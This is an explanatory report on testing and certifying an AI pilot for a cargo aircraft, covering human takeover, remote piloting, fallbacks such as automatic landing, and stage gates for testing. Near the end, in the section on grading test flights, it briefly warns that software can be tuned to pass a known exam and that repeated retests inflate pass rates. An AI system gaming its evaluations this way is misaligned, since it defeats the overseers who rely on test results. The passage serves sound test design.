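If the AI pilot hands over only when a flight leaves its envelope, the human flies only in difficult situations. Suppose a pilot supervises 500 flights a year and one in 50 leaves the envelope. The pilot then flies ten times a year, always in deteriorating conditions or with something broken, and misses the 490 easy flights that would normally keep them in practice. If the developer improves the AI pilot so that only one flight in 500 leaves the envelope, the pilot takes over once a year. Dangerous moments become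 rarer, but the pilot is less practised when one occurs. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Takeover training that focused on handling the aircraft would therefore help least with the skills that had declined most.

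A small recent experiment suggests the same. Martos and Duerksen (2026), in *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*, asked three licensed pilots to work out by hand whether a loaded aircraft would balance within its limits, a calculation pilots normally leave to software. All three got it wrong. Nobody had tested the same pilots when they were newly qualified, so this doesn't prove they had lost the skill. Martos and Duerksen suspect the requirement for this skill is out of date. That is reasonable as long as the software works, but a human may have to take over because the software has failed.

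### What might help

Earlier warning has the best evidence, mainly from Pipkorn's track experiment. The gain there came from more time to look at the road, so a longer warning helps most when the human can see or read something useful during it, and an extra minute would help little if the camera picture were blank.

Warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, then get worse. People may take a very early request for a false alarm, or lose alertness while they wait. The curve is qualitative, and nobody has established where it peaks for pilots. An operator could avoid some of the problem by separating the forecast from the request. The parcel aircraft might announce five minutes ahead that haze could force a takeover, and ask the pilot to act only when that became likely. In the studies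 that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second faster, though this rests on five studies at most. The pilot would also have already looked at the weather, which would probably help more.

In theory, a gradual handover would give the pilot some of the context that Bainbridge thought was missing. The machine could keep the wings level while the human took over navigation and then, a minute later, the steering. However, most simulator experiments switch the automation off as soon as the driver brakes or steers, so they provide little evidence about slower handovers. Sharing control also carries a risk that each side will leave something to the other. Human pilots deal with this by announcing who has control, and an AI pilot would need an equally clear rule for every task it hands over.

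On the X-62A, Guardrails blended the human's commands with the machine's and gave the human less authority near the boundary. At an envelope exit, the human instead needs more authority as the boundary approaches, because the machine's judgement has become doubtful.

Scheduled manual flying directly addresses lack of practice, and the FAA has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. An AI pilot's human partner might fly every tenth trip by hand. Casner's results suggest that the human should also navigate and make the decisions on those trips, because these skills faded more without practice than the ability to hold the aircraft steady. But operators will schedule this practice in good weather, and real takeovers will happen in bad weather, so pilots also have to train in simulators with events that come at unexpected moments.

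A display of the remaining margin might help the pilot anticipate a takeover. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, gave drivers in a simulator a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain, and those drivers coped better when it failed. But the automation has to detect its own uncertainty. If haze makes the cameras overestimate visibility, the display will show a larger margin than the aircraft actually has.

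Even a correct display can be hard to use. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, analyse an invented air traffic control system that recommends landing sequences. They list advice that keeps changing, and advice that takes too long to understand, as failures in their own right. Either may lead an operator to ignore the system, or to accept its recommendations without understanding them. They ran no experiment, but the parcel aircraft could have the first problem. If visibility hovers around the 5-mile limit, a light that turns red below the limit and green above it will flicker. The usual fix is to keep the light red until visibility clearly improves, say to 5.5 miles. Displaying "visibility 5.6 miles and falling, about three minutes left" would also be better than displaying a confidence score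 of 0.83.

### When the pilot is on the ground

A remote pilot has a harder job than one on board, partly because they can't feel the aircraft shake, hear a change in engine sound or look out of a side window. They see through the aircraft's sensors, so if the AI pilot hands over control because haze has degraded its camera images, the human receives the same degraded images. A takeover then helps only if the human can interpret them better or fly without them, for example by using instruments and help from air traffic control.

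Delay on the control link makes hand flying difficult. Suppose pictures take half a second to reach the pilot and commands take another half-second to get back. If a gust starts to roll the aircraft at 10 degrees per second, it has rolled at least 10 degrees before any correction arrives, even if the pilot reacts instantly. The pilot also sees no immediate effect from the correction, so tends to add more and overcorrect. The US Air Force had this problem with drones that crews flew by satellite from another continent, so for years it used separate crews near the runway, with a direct radio link, for take-off and landing.

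Alternatively, the remote pilot can choose a heading, altitude or landing place while a conventional autopilot on board makes the fast corrections. Martos and Duerksen's simulator experiment gives this some support. Three licensed pilots flew a simulated remote aircraft with fairly conventional displays and moderate automation. Three people who had never flown used controls that set the flight path directly, in a system that handled equipment failures automatically. The beginners flew more precisely and did better in emergencies. The experiment had only six participants, and the groups differed in both automation and experience, so it can't measure the size of any effect. It suggests, though, that good controls may matter more than manual flying skill for this job. But a remote pilot who depends on the autopilot can't rescue the aircraft if the autopilot fails.

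Taking control can itself go wrong when the pilot is on the ground. In April 2006 a US border patrol Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console froze and he switched to the one beside it. The NTSB found that he hadn't first matched the positions of the levers on the two consoles. A lever that had controlled the camera now controlled the engine, and its position cut off the fuel. A pilot taking over in a cockpit doesn't have to match levers, because there is only one set of engine levers and it is already in the right position.

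Companies will want one remote pilot to look after several aircraft, since a pilot for each would remove much of the saving. Suppose ten parcel aircraft make one-hour flights, one flight in 50 leaves its envelope, and each takeover occupies the pilot for 15 minutes. If the exits are independent, the chance that another aircraft needs the pilot during a takeover is about 4%, which means slightly less than one overlap in 1,000 flight hours. False alarms make overlaps more likely. With the monitor that raised 68 alarms in 1,000 flights, the chance rises to about 14% if each alarm also occupies the pilot for 15 minutes.

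Those figures hold only if the aircraft get into difficulty separately. Aircraft in the same region share the weather, so one bank of haze could push all ten out of their envelopes within minutes. If each then needed the pilot for only five minutes, the last would wait 45 minutes. Waymo's cars had the same problem during the San Francisco power cut.

People already miss things under this kind of load. Larwood and colleagues based their invented example on an incident in December 2023, when an air traffic controller missed an opportunity to let an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency land earlier. British investigators pointed to his "complex and high workload scenario". A remote pilot with ten aircraft would also need to remember which one was calling, where it was and what it had been doing.

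An operator can reduce the load by spreading each pilot's aircraft over different regions, keeping spare pilots on call, and launching fewer flights when the forecast is doubtful. To decide how many pilots it needs, the operator would sensibly take the worst event it can foresee affecting many aircraft, such as fog over every airport on the route, and count how many would need help at once. If that number exceeds the number of free pilots, the AI must fly the remaining aircraft without human help until a pilot is available.

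## What must the machine do if nobody takes over?

The remote pilot of the parcel aircraft may be asleep, busy with another aircraft, or cut off by a failed radio link. The software must then end the flight safely by itself, and the way it does this is called its *fallback*. Pilots without an instrument rating also need a fallback in case they fly into cloud by mistake. The University of Illinois developed and tested one in 1954, funded by the foundation of a pilots' association that wanted to reduce bad-weather accidents.

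### Three minutes in cloud

*180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954) tested 20 pilots aged 19 to 60 in simulated cloud. None had instrument training or had flown the type of aircraft used, a Beechcraft Bonanza, solo. They wore blue goggles behind amber windows, which together hid the outside world but left the instruments visible. The researchers covered the artificial horizon, and the pilots had to fly straight and level using a turn indicator and the few instruments legally required for visual flight.

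Nineteen of the twenty pilots went into a graveyard spiral. The aircraft starts to bank without the pilot noticing or correcting it, the nose drops, and the speed builds up. The pilot pulls back to slow down, which only tightens the turn. The twentieth pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft was about to stall. The pilots took between 20 seconds and 8 minutes to get into danger, with an average of 178 seconds, and seven lasted 65 seconds or less. An instructor took over at that point, so these are the times it took to reach a dangerous state, not to crash.

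Each pilot then had four lessons of about an hour, and two pilots needed a fifth. They learned to take their hands off the control wheel, lower the landing gear to add drag, reduce power, and set the trim and then the engine to positions already marked in the cockpit. The aircraft then settled by itself at 95 miles per hour and a constant altitude. The pilot had little left to do except keep one needle centred with the rudder pedals, turn round by the compass and fly back out.

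In the final test, each pilot flew the whole procedure three times, and 59 of the 60 attempts succeeded. In the failed attempt, the pilot forgot to set the power for level flight and sank to about 100 feet before the instructor mentioned it. Two pilots later tried to smooth out the aircraft's bobbing by keeping their hands on the wheel, but this made it worse.

These pilots took the test soon after their lessons and knew that the simulated cloud was coming, so the experiment can't show how they would have done in a real cloud a year later. But they learned the skill quickly. Each pilot spent about two hours wearing the goggles, including both tests, which is less than the three hours of instrument flying that every private pilot now has to log. The private pilot's practical test now also covers basic instrument flying.

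An AI pilot could have an advantage over human pilots who carry on when they should turn back, because its run-time monitor can start the fallback without anyone having to admit a mistake.

The Illinois procedure also suggests how to design a fallback for a machine. It did not use the view outside, which the pilots had lost, and it relied on the aircraft's natural stability instead of the pilot's skill. The parcel aircraft's equivalent would be a conventional autopilot that levels the wings and turns back using motion sensors, without the cameras. An examiner could test it separately from the AI pilot. Bryan and colleagues made the task harder by loading their Bonanza to its maximum weight, with its center of gravity as far back as the rules allowed. An examiner should likewise test the fallback from the worst state in which it might have to take over.

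### How a car gives up

Car regulators already require something similar. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. When the car approaches its exit, or meets roadworks or bad weather that it can't handle, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. It also shuts off whatever the driver was watching on the car's screens.

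If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the takeover demand begins, except after a severe failure, when it may start the manoeuvre at once. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments but below the slowest, so the car will start braking before some willing drivers have taken over.

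A car that continues at 60 km/h for those ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 200 metres to stop. At 130 km/h it needs about 520 metres, and a stationary car in a fast lane is a serious hazard. The regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h, up to 130 km/h, only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. The manufacturer must demonstrate the manoeuvre to the approval body along with the rest of the system. The speed rule is a useful model for aviation because it makes a wider operational envelope conditional on a better fallback.

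Few people have bought such a car. Mercedes-Benz began selling the best-known system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022. It initially worked in dense motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later at up to 95 km/h. The American version worked only on approved motorways, in good weather and daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Mercedes left the system out of its updated S-Class and EQS models in 2026, citing weak demand and high production costs. Its technical chief has since conceded that Drive Pilot came too early and that its narrow operating conditions made it less useful to customers.

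BMW is also dropping its system from the updated 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved its own in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). These systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and regularly switched themselves off. Carmakers now prefer systems that work in many more places but require the driver to watch the road throughout. Mercedes says it is still developing a version that lets the driver look away at up to 130 km/h, but it has given no date.

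The problem was that the envelope was too narrow to be worth the price. None of these companies blamed the minimum risk manoeuvre. A parcel aircraft operator has more to gain than a motorist who wants to read in a traffic jam, because the operator saves a pilot's time on every flight. But it would also lose customers if its aircraft kept turning back.

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to make a safety case and run a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185 and notes that the drafters amended its fallback requirements shortly before adoption. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its fallback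 has to work every time the car leaves its envelope.

### An aircraft has to land somewhere

A car can stop on the hard shoulder and stay there for hours, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay up, and it burns fuel as it does. The Guardrails system on the X-62A needed a backup manoeuvre that ended in a state the aircraft could maintain indefinitely. A level turn is good enough for a few minutes. Over a few hours, the aircraft can only meet that requirement by being parked on the ground, so every fallback for an aircraft has to end in a landing.

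*Holding* postpones the landing by flying the aircraft in an oval pattern over a fixed place. Each circuit usually takes about four minutes, so 45 minutes of spare fuel allows about 11. This makes sense if a shower is passing over the airport or the remote pilot will be free in ten minutes. If fog is spreading, holding burns fuel that the aircraft could have used to fly away from it.

Turning back worked in the Illinois experiment because the researchers assumed clear air behind the aircraft. That assumption is fair for a single bank of cloud but poor for haze. Suppose visibility is falling by one mile every five minutes across the whole region, and the parcel aircraft turns back halfway through a one-hour flight. Visibility at the departure airport will drop by six miles during the 30-minute return, so it must be at least 11 miles when the aircraft turns round to meet the required 5 miles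 when it arrives.

*Diverting* to a third airport avoids this problem if the weather there is different. The nearest airport may be a bad choice because it probably has the same fog. US rules normally require a flight under IFR to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to an alternate airport and then fly for another 45 minutes, unless the forecast for the destination is good. The parcel aircraft's envelope names only two airports, so its developer would have to survey a third and test landings there.

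Under a similar US rule, airlines flying twin-engine aircraft must normally stay within an hour's flight, on one engine, of an adequate airport. As with the motorway cars, a wider envelope requires a better fallback, so an airline that wants to fly further from an airport must satisfy the FAA that its engines, maintenance and procedures are good enough for a longer diversion.

### When the radio link fails

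Losing the control link is an unusual way to leave the operational envelope, because the AI pilot may still be flying well in clear weather and only the human backup is gone. The greatest danger at first may be a sudden turn that surprises everyone nearby.

Human pilots have a procedure for losing radio contact. In clear weather, the pilot keeps to visual flight and lands as soon as practicable. In cloud, the pilot follows the route that controllers last assigned or said to expect or, if there is none, the route in the flight plan, at altitudes set by the rules. Controllers can't speak to the pilot, but they know where the aircraft is going and can move other traffic out of its way.

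Remotely piloted aircraft have *lost-link routes* that work the same way. The operator programs the route before take-off and gives it to air traffic control. When the link fails, the aircraft transmits transponder code 7400, which appears on controllers' screens, and then follows the route to a landing site or a place where it can wait for the link to return.

The parcel aircraft treats the link as lost after a gap of three seconds. If it diverted to another airport after every such gap, it would disrupt controllers' work and seldom complete a delivery. It would do better to continue along its cleared route for perhaps a minute and divert only if the link were still lost. It should then land reasonably soon, even in perfect weather, because no pilot could intervene if a second problem arose. The link may return during the diversion, so the aircraft should keep to its plan until the remote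 pilot deliberately takes control. Otherwise, it could abandon the plan as soon as a signal arrived, before anyone on the ground was ready.

A lost-link route also assumes that the rest of the aircraft works. When the Predator B pilot near Nogales accidentally cut off the fuel in 2006, he shut down the ground station's radio link, hoping the aircraft would follow its lost-link procedure. According to the NTSB, it should then have climbed to 15,000 feet and flown to a set area to wait. Without an engine it couldn't climb, and it descended until it crashed. The procedure evidently didn't cover engine failure. A developer has to test the fallback together with the failures that might trigger it.

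### Garmin Autoland

Automatic landing is the most complete fallback now in service on light aircraft. Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, but they follow radio beams at specially equipped runways while trained pilots watch. Garmin designed its Autoland system for a small aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed. The FAA first approved it in 2020.

A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button, or it can start itself if the pilot seems unresponsive. It chooses an airport within fuel range by comparing runways, weather and terrain. It then announces the emergency by radio, flies an approach by satellite navigation, lands, brakes, and shuts down the engines. The pilot can switch it off at any time.

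Garmin Autoland's first emergency use came on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers. Thurber (2025), in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, reports that the aircraft had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. At that height, people can fly an aircraft for only a few minutes before lack of oxygen incapacitates them. The aircraft's emergency descent mode engaged, Autoland took over, and the aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

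Neither pilot was incapacitated. According to their company, Buffalo River Aviation, they had put on oxygen masks at once and could have taken control. They chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. The company also pointed out that the pilots couldn't keep some of the system's help while doing the rest themselves. Meanwhile, the system was automatically transmitting a radio message to controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, because its designers had built it for that case. Thurber also reports that the King Air flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough for a crew to do without cabin pressure.

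Neither the FAA nor the NTSB appears to have released any findings about the flight. AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reproduces an FAA statement that the agency was investigating, that the plane landed at about 2:20 p.m., and that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation, according to a news report copied into an Italian aviation forum under the title *La prima volta dell'autoland*. The detailed accounts therefore come from the manufacturer and the operator, which both have an interest in the system's reputation.

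One successful landing can't establish a failure rate. This one was also an easier case than the system's designers had in mind, because two conscious pilots were monitoring the system and could have taken over. Still, it worked in real cloud and over real mountains, and the pilots, both professionals, decided they were safer leaving it on.

Autoland also depends heavily on satellite navigation, which can fail. In May 2026 an air ambulance flight in New Mexico crashed on a visual approach, killing all four people on board. AIN's *NTSB Preliminary Report Notes GPS Jamming in Fatal King Air Crash* (2026) reports that investigators noted jamming of the satellite signal. Preliminary reports don't assign a cause, and the jamming may not have contributed to the crash. Even so, developers can't assume that jamming affects only aircraft near a war.

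### If it can land in cloud, why keep it out?

Autoland raises an awkward objection to limited envelopes. If a machine can reach a runway safely from wherever it leaves its envelope, including from inside cloud, it seems able to fly in cloud already, so an authority that trusts the fallback might as well approve the AI pilot for all weather.

Pilots raised an early version of this problem in 1954, when they worried that graduates of the Illinois course would use their new skill to keep flying through cloud instead of getting out. In response, Bryan and colleagues added an exercise in which the instructor asks the pilot to fly to a particular place without seeing outside. Bryan and colleagues expected every graduate to fail, because the exercise requires radio navigation, which the course didn't teach. They didn't try it on the 20 pilots in the study, but their prediction is very likely right.

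The answer is less simple for Autoland, because it can fly through cloud to a particular runway. But its flight is treated as an emergency, so controllers clear other aircraft out of its way, and it can choose the longest runway in the best weather, even if that's not where the passengers or cargo were going. It announces its plans by radio but can't follow a controller's instructions to slow down, wait, or land behind another aircraft. A routine flight in cloud has to follow such instructions and reach the right airport, often while several other aircraft are trying to land there too. If ten aircraft using Autoland headed for the same airport in fog, controllers couldn't clear a path for each one.

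The fallback is also needed much less often than a system used on routine flights. If the parcel aircraft has to land by itself only when its remote pilot is late, it will do so roughly once in 15,000 flights. If the automatic landing failed once in 1,000 attempts, it would cause about one accident in 15 million flights. A developer who used the same system for 15,000 routine flights in cloud would expect 15 accidents.

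That comparison may overstate the fallback's safety, because the haze that causes an exit could also delay the remote pilot and make the landing harder. If the landing failed one time in ten under those conditions, the rate would be one accident in 150,000 flights. The turn away from bad weather must also be far more reliable than the landing, because the aircraft would ideally make that turn by itself on every exit, before it hands over control.

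The objection is right that operators will be tempted to rely on a fallback as it improves. If a company launches into doubtful forecasts because the aircraft can always land itself, one flight in five might leave the envelope instead of one in 50, which would make accidents of this kind ten times as frequent. An authority could prevent this by requiring a report every time the fallback runs and tightening the weather limits for departure if it runs too often. Regulation 157 already requires cars to carry a recorder from which investigators can reconstruct how the system and the driver interacted. If the fallback's record in cloud became good enough, the developer could apply for a wider envelope, with tests of everything else that routine flight in cloud requires.

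### Exits with no safe way out

Some exits from the operational envelope leave the aircraft with no safe fallback. The operator can only make these exits rare, and must do most of that work before take-off.

| Exit | Why a fallback doesn't help | What the operator can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The only engine stops at low altitude over a town | The aircraft can't glide far enough to reach open ground | Choose airports with open ground at both ends, or use an aircraft with two engines |
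| A vehicle drives onto the runway during the landing roll | The aircraft is going too fast to stop and too slowly to take off again | Control access to the runway |
| Fog closes every airport within range | Holding and diverting only use up fuel | Keep an alternate airport in a different weather system within reach |
| Satellite navigation and the control link both fail above unbroken cloud | The cameras see only cloud, the position estimate drifts, and nobody can send directions | Carry a second kind of radio navigation, or stay where the ground is visible |
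| Ice builds up faster than the aircraft can remove it | The aircraft can't maintain height and may have mountains below it | Cancel the flight when forecasters expect icing on the route |
| The run-time monitor misses the exit | The fallback never starts | Measure the monitor's misses separately for each cause |

The two failures above cloud could happen to the parcel aircraft in weather that its envelope allows. It may fly as long as it stays 1,000 feet above any cloud, and its table doesn't require a gap to descend through. Its motion sensors can track its position for a while, but even a good airliner unit drifts by about a nautical mile in an hour, which is far too much for finding a runway. The developer would have to add a condition about seeing the ground or give the aircraft another way to navigate.

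If an uncrewed aircraft can't land safely, it can fly to an empty area and come down there on purpose, with a parachute if it has one. Drone operators call this last resort *flight termination*, and it would be unacceptable with passengers on board. It sacrifices the aircraft and the parcels to protect people on the ground, but it works only if the aircraft can still determine its position and steer. An operator might therefore choose a longer route over farmland instead of a direct one over suburbs, so that an empty field is always within gliding distance.

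## In what order should the tests run, and what opens the next stage?

A developer can simulate a lost-link diversion thousands of times before risking an aircraft on one, but a simulator reproduces only the failures someone has programmed into it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Methods that cover huge numbers of situations have to simplify them, and the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many.

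The guidebook therefore recommends alternating between cheap tests and realistic ones. Testers run large batches of cheap tests, use the results to choose the conditions most worth testing accurately, and then test those more realistically. They start with single components, such as a camera and the network that interprets its images, and work up to the whole aircraft. The guidebook covers only military systems and doesn't claim that its methods guarantee success, but the same reasoning applies to a parcel aircraft.

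An AI pilot could go through six stages: a requirements review, simulation, tests on the real flight computer, flight with a safety pilot, supervised use, and unsupervised use in a very small envelope. Each stage ends at a *stage gate*, a set of written criteria the system must meet before it moves on. The developer should write the criteria before seeing any results, because a team that has spent a year on the software will find reasons to accept a marginal score.

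A sequence like this suits a finished product, but developers keep changing an AI pilot's software. As a near-term step, Livermore and Leonard describe keeping the familiar phases of planning a test, flying it and analysing the results, but repeating them in short cycles so that each analysis shapes the next plan. Their long-term goal is an approach from commercial software, in which developers, testers and users work as one team, every change goes automatically into a test environment, and testers keep collecting data after the system enters service. A developer can combine the two approaches by testing continuously in simulation, where a crash does no damage, and freezing one version of the software before each gate so that the version that passes is the one that flies.

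### Before the first flight

The requirements review is the cheapest stage, and it can catch omissions that every later test would repeat. If the envelope leaves out air temperature, for example, nobody will plan a test on a hot day. The Department of Defense wants testers to take part from the start. The requirements should state which decisions the aircraft has to make, what information each one requires, the conditions in which it will be made, and how to judge the result. A review can't establish whether the software meets these requirements.

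The review should also examine how the people and machines control each other. In *system-theoretic process analysis*, a team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command, the team asks what could happen if the command never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong moment, or lasted too long or too briefly. For instance, handing control to the remote pilot is dangerous if the radio link has just failed or the aircraft is in a steep bank.

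According to the Department of Defense, one team did this analysis for an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures as a result. Some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the transition safe might have been unsafe. The method gives no probabilities, so nobody can say how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident. But a limited envelope depends heavily on handovers, and the mandatory reviews had missed these problems. Livermore and Leonard give a practical reason for doing the analysis early: flight testers rarely get a new requirement accepted until something unusual has happened in a test.

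Simulation can cover far more situations than any flight programme, and the Department of Defense mentions trillions of scenarios. Most of them are uninformative because the software is certain to pass or fail. If the parcel aircraft always lands safely in a simulated 5-knot crosswind and never in 25 knots, the most useful flights are near its 12-knot limit. Concentrating flights there saves money only if the simulator is right about the easy cases, so the developer should fly a few of those too.

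When flight results differ from the simulation, the guidebook tells testers to find the flaw in the model, fix it and rerun the earlier tests. Suppose the simulator predicts touchdowns within 3 metres of the centreline, but real ones are 8 metres off because a hangar deflects the wind. Adjusting the steering might fix the landings on that runway, but simulated landings near buildings would still be wrong.

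*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing feeds simulated sensor signals to the real flight computer on a bench. It can show whether the components exchange the right data and whether decisions arrive in time. If the camera software takes 0.08 seconds per image on a developer's workstation but 0.4 seconds on the flight computer, an aircraft at 120 knots travels 25 metres before it can respond to an image, instead of 5. Livermore and Leonard call this stage a "dress rehearsal" because testers can see the software's odd choices on the ground before a safety pilot has to react to them. The images still come from a simulator, so bench tests can't show how haze or a dirty lens affects the real camera.

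### Flying with a safety pilot

Test flights can begin with small, cheap aircraft, which Livermore and Leonard recommend as stand-ins for full-size ones because a mistake does less damage and testers can fly more often. Some of these flights can take place while simulation continues. A small drone can help show whether route-planning software works outdoors, but not how a loaded turboprop responds to a gust on landing. To test that, the developer could install the system in a turboprop of the same type that has a cockpit, with a safety pilot on board.

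Some dangerous encounters can stay partly simulated. To test collision avoidance, testers can fly a real aircraft towards one that exists only in a computer. The software receives the same data as it would from a real aircraft, with no risk of a collision. The simulated aircraft doesn't appear on camera, though, so the cameras need a separate test with a real one passing at a safe distance.

The US Air Force's Have Remy project, which developed a method for training and evaluating combat AI, also left live flights until its final stage. Aerospace America reports that in one such flight in 2025, AI flew an F-16 with two people on board through missile-evasion manoeuvres.

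Air Force testers normally assume that the pilot is competent and evaluate only the aircraft. With an AI pilot, they must also evaluate some of the pilot's work, so Livermore and Leonard recommend a "pilot training approach". Their example is a grading sheet adapted from a military pilot training syllabus. Evaluators grade 12 elements, including communication, risk management, decision making and emergencies, from 0 (a significant lack of ability) to 4 (exceeding the desired standard).

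A grade of "D", for dangerous, in any element fails the whole test and ends it immediately. An evaluator can fail the software even if no harm resulted, for instance because it took too long to decide. A "U" means nobody observed the element. A stage gate should count a U as a missing test, because otherwise an AI pilot that never faced an emergency could move to the next stage without being tested on one.

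Livermore and Leonard suggest using instructors from several units to make the marks less subjective, and retesting after each correction until the software meets the minimum standards. But repeated attempts make a pass less convincing. An inadequate system with a one in ten chance of passing each test by luck has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent attempts. Testers should therefore report every attempt and use new scenarios each time, since a developer can easily tune software to a known exam.

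### Scoring the safety pilot's interventions

Flight testers have had no standard way to record how serious a safety pilot's intervention was. Robert Joslin, a former military and FAA test pilot, proposed the *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale* in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). A pilot intervenes by overriding the automation, or doing something it has neglected, to keep the flight safe. The tester assigns one of three levels by following a chart of yes-or-no questions about whether the pilot intervened, whether the flight could continue using normal procedures, and whether anyone's safety was in danger. The tester then records whether the pilot used an existing procedure, such as one from the emergency checklist, or had to adapt or invent one.

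| Level | Condition | What the pilot avoided | Existing procedure | Adapted or invented procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Inconvenience, with no effect on safety | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Abnormal | Minor damage or minor injury | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Emergency | Major damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

The format comes from the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate an aircraft's handling. After flying a set task, the pilot answers whether the aircraft is controllable, whether adequate performance is possible with a tolerable workload, and whether the handling is satisfactory without improvement. In the version reproduced in Defense Acquisition Magazine, ratings run from 1, for excellent handling, to 10, for an aircraft that will go out of control during part of the task. Both scales use a few questions to turn a judgement into a number that testers can compare across flights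 and aircraft.

A Cooper-Harper rating describes the effort the pilot has just made, while an intervention rating requires the tester to estimate what would have happened if the pilot had done nothing. Unlike the Cooper-Harper scale, which separates satisfactory aircraft from those that need improvement, the intervention scale has no pass mark, so each stage gate needs one.

In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk to flight testers, Joslin says that someone who isn't flying should fill in the card during the flight. He puts any intervention during take-off, departure, approach or landing at Level 3, because even a simple manoeuvre can be dangerous near the ground. In one of his examples, which scored 5, the pilot had to step in to avoid missing the runway, although the guidance display indicated that the aircraft was on course. In another, which scored 1, the pilot had to intervene because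 the aircraft was doing 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the US limit is 250.

These examples come from voluntary incident reports, because Joslin had no access to flight test reports. His search for words like "automation" and "intervention" found 139 reports, some of them irrelevant. The scores ranged from 1 to 5, so the scale can apparently sort a variety of events. But nobody had verified the reports, none was about AI, and the talk doesn't compare the scores of different raters. The scale is promising but still needs a trial on real test flights.

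A cautious safety pilot can make the AI look worse on this scale than a trusting one would. Suppose the AI pilot drifts to one side on ten approaches and would correct itself on nine of them. The cautious pilot takes over all ten times, while the trusting pilot waits and takes over once. Each takeover scores at least 5 because the aircraft is landing. The same flying is recorded as ten Level 3 interventions with the cautious pilot and one with the trusting pilot.

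In cruise, a pilot who takes over early may record a 1 for a problem that would have become a 5 a minute later. An average score could therefore be misleading, so testers would do better to report the number of interventions at each level.

Testers should also check afterwards whether each intervention was appropriate, as Defense Acquisition Magazine recommends. They could load the aircraft's state at the moment of takeover into a simulator and let the AI continue. If the simulator is accurate, this would identify the cautious pilot's nine unnecessary takeovers. It wouldn't identify occasions when a trusting pilot should have intervened but didn't, so testers also have to search recordings of uneventful flights for narrow margins.

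Agreed limits would reduce the differences in when safety pilots take over. For example, all of them could take over whenever the aircraft was more than 10 metres off the centreline below 200 feet. They must still be free to act sooner, because a pilot who worries about spoiling the test result may wait too long.

### From supervised to unsupervised use

In supervised use, the aircraft carries real parcels while a remote pilot watches throughout. It encounters things that a test programme may leave out, such as a busy radio frequency, a dirty camera or a late runway report. A briefing published by the FAA (2022) recommends releasing minimal assistance features first and adding to them gradually, to verify performance and build trust at the same time. But pilots who get used to the system on fifty easy flights may come to trust it more than the evidence justifies.

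Supervised flights give little evidence of how well a remote pilot will take over after doing something else. The operator could add trials in which the responsible pilot does other work while a second pilot watches, much as a hidden driver did in Pipkorn's track experiment.

The parcel aircraft's first unsupervised flights should use only part of its full envelope. They might be limited to one aircraft, at least 8 miles of visibility and at most 6 knots of crosswind, over a route that is mostly farmland. These flights can show how often alarms occur in service and how pilots respond after hours without one. They show little about conditions near the full limits, so a hundred calm flights wouldn't justify allowing a 12-knot crosswind. The operator could instead relax one limit at a time, with a pilot watching the first flights in the new conditions.

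The table gives possible gates for the parcel aircraft. Each gate also needs a minimum number of tests, which depends on how rare failures have to be.

| Stage | What the gate requires |
|---|---|
| Requirements review | Every condition in the envelope has a limit, a measurement and a planned test. The team has dealt with every hazard in its analysis. |
| Simulation | No unexplained failures remain inside the envelope. The fallback works from the worst permitted state. An independent team has run scenarios that the developer hasn't seen. |
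| Hardware in the loop | The frozen software meets its time limits on the flight computer, even when sensors fail. The results match the simulation. |
| Flight with a safety pilot | The final version has no "dangerous" grades, no unobserved elements and no Level 3 interventions that reviewers judged necessary. Flights match predictions that the team wrote down beforehand. |
| Supervised use | Remote pilots take over within the time limit when an alarm surprises them. The monitor's misses and false alarms are within their limits for each cause. |
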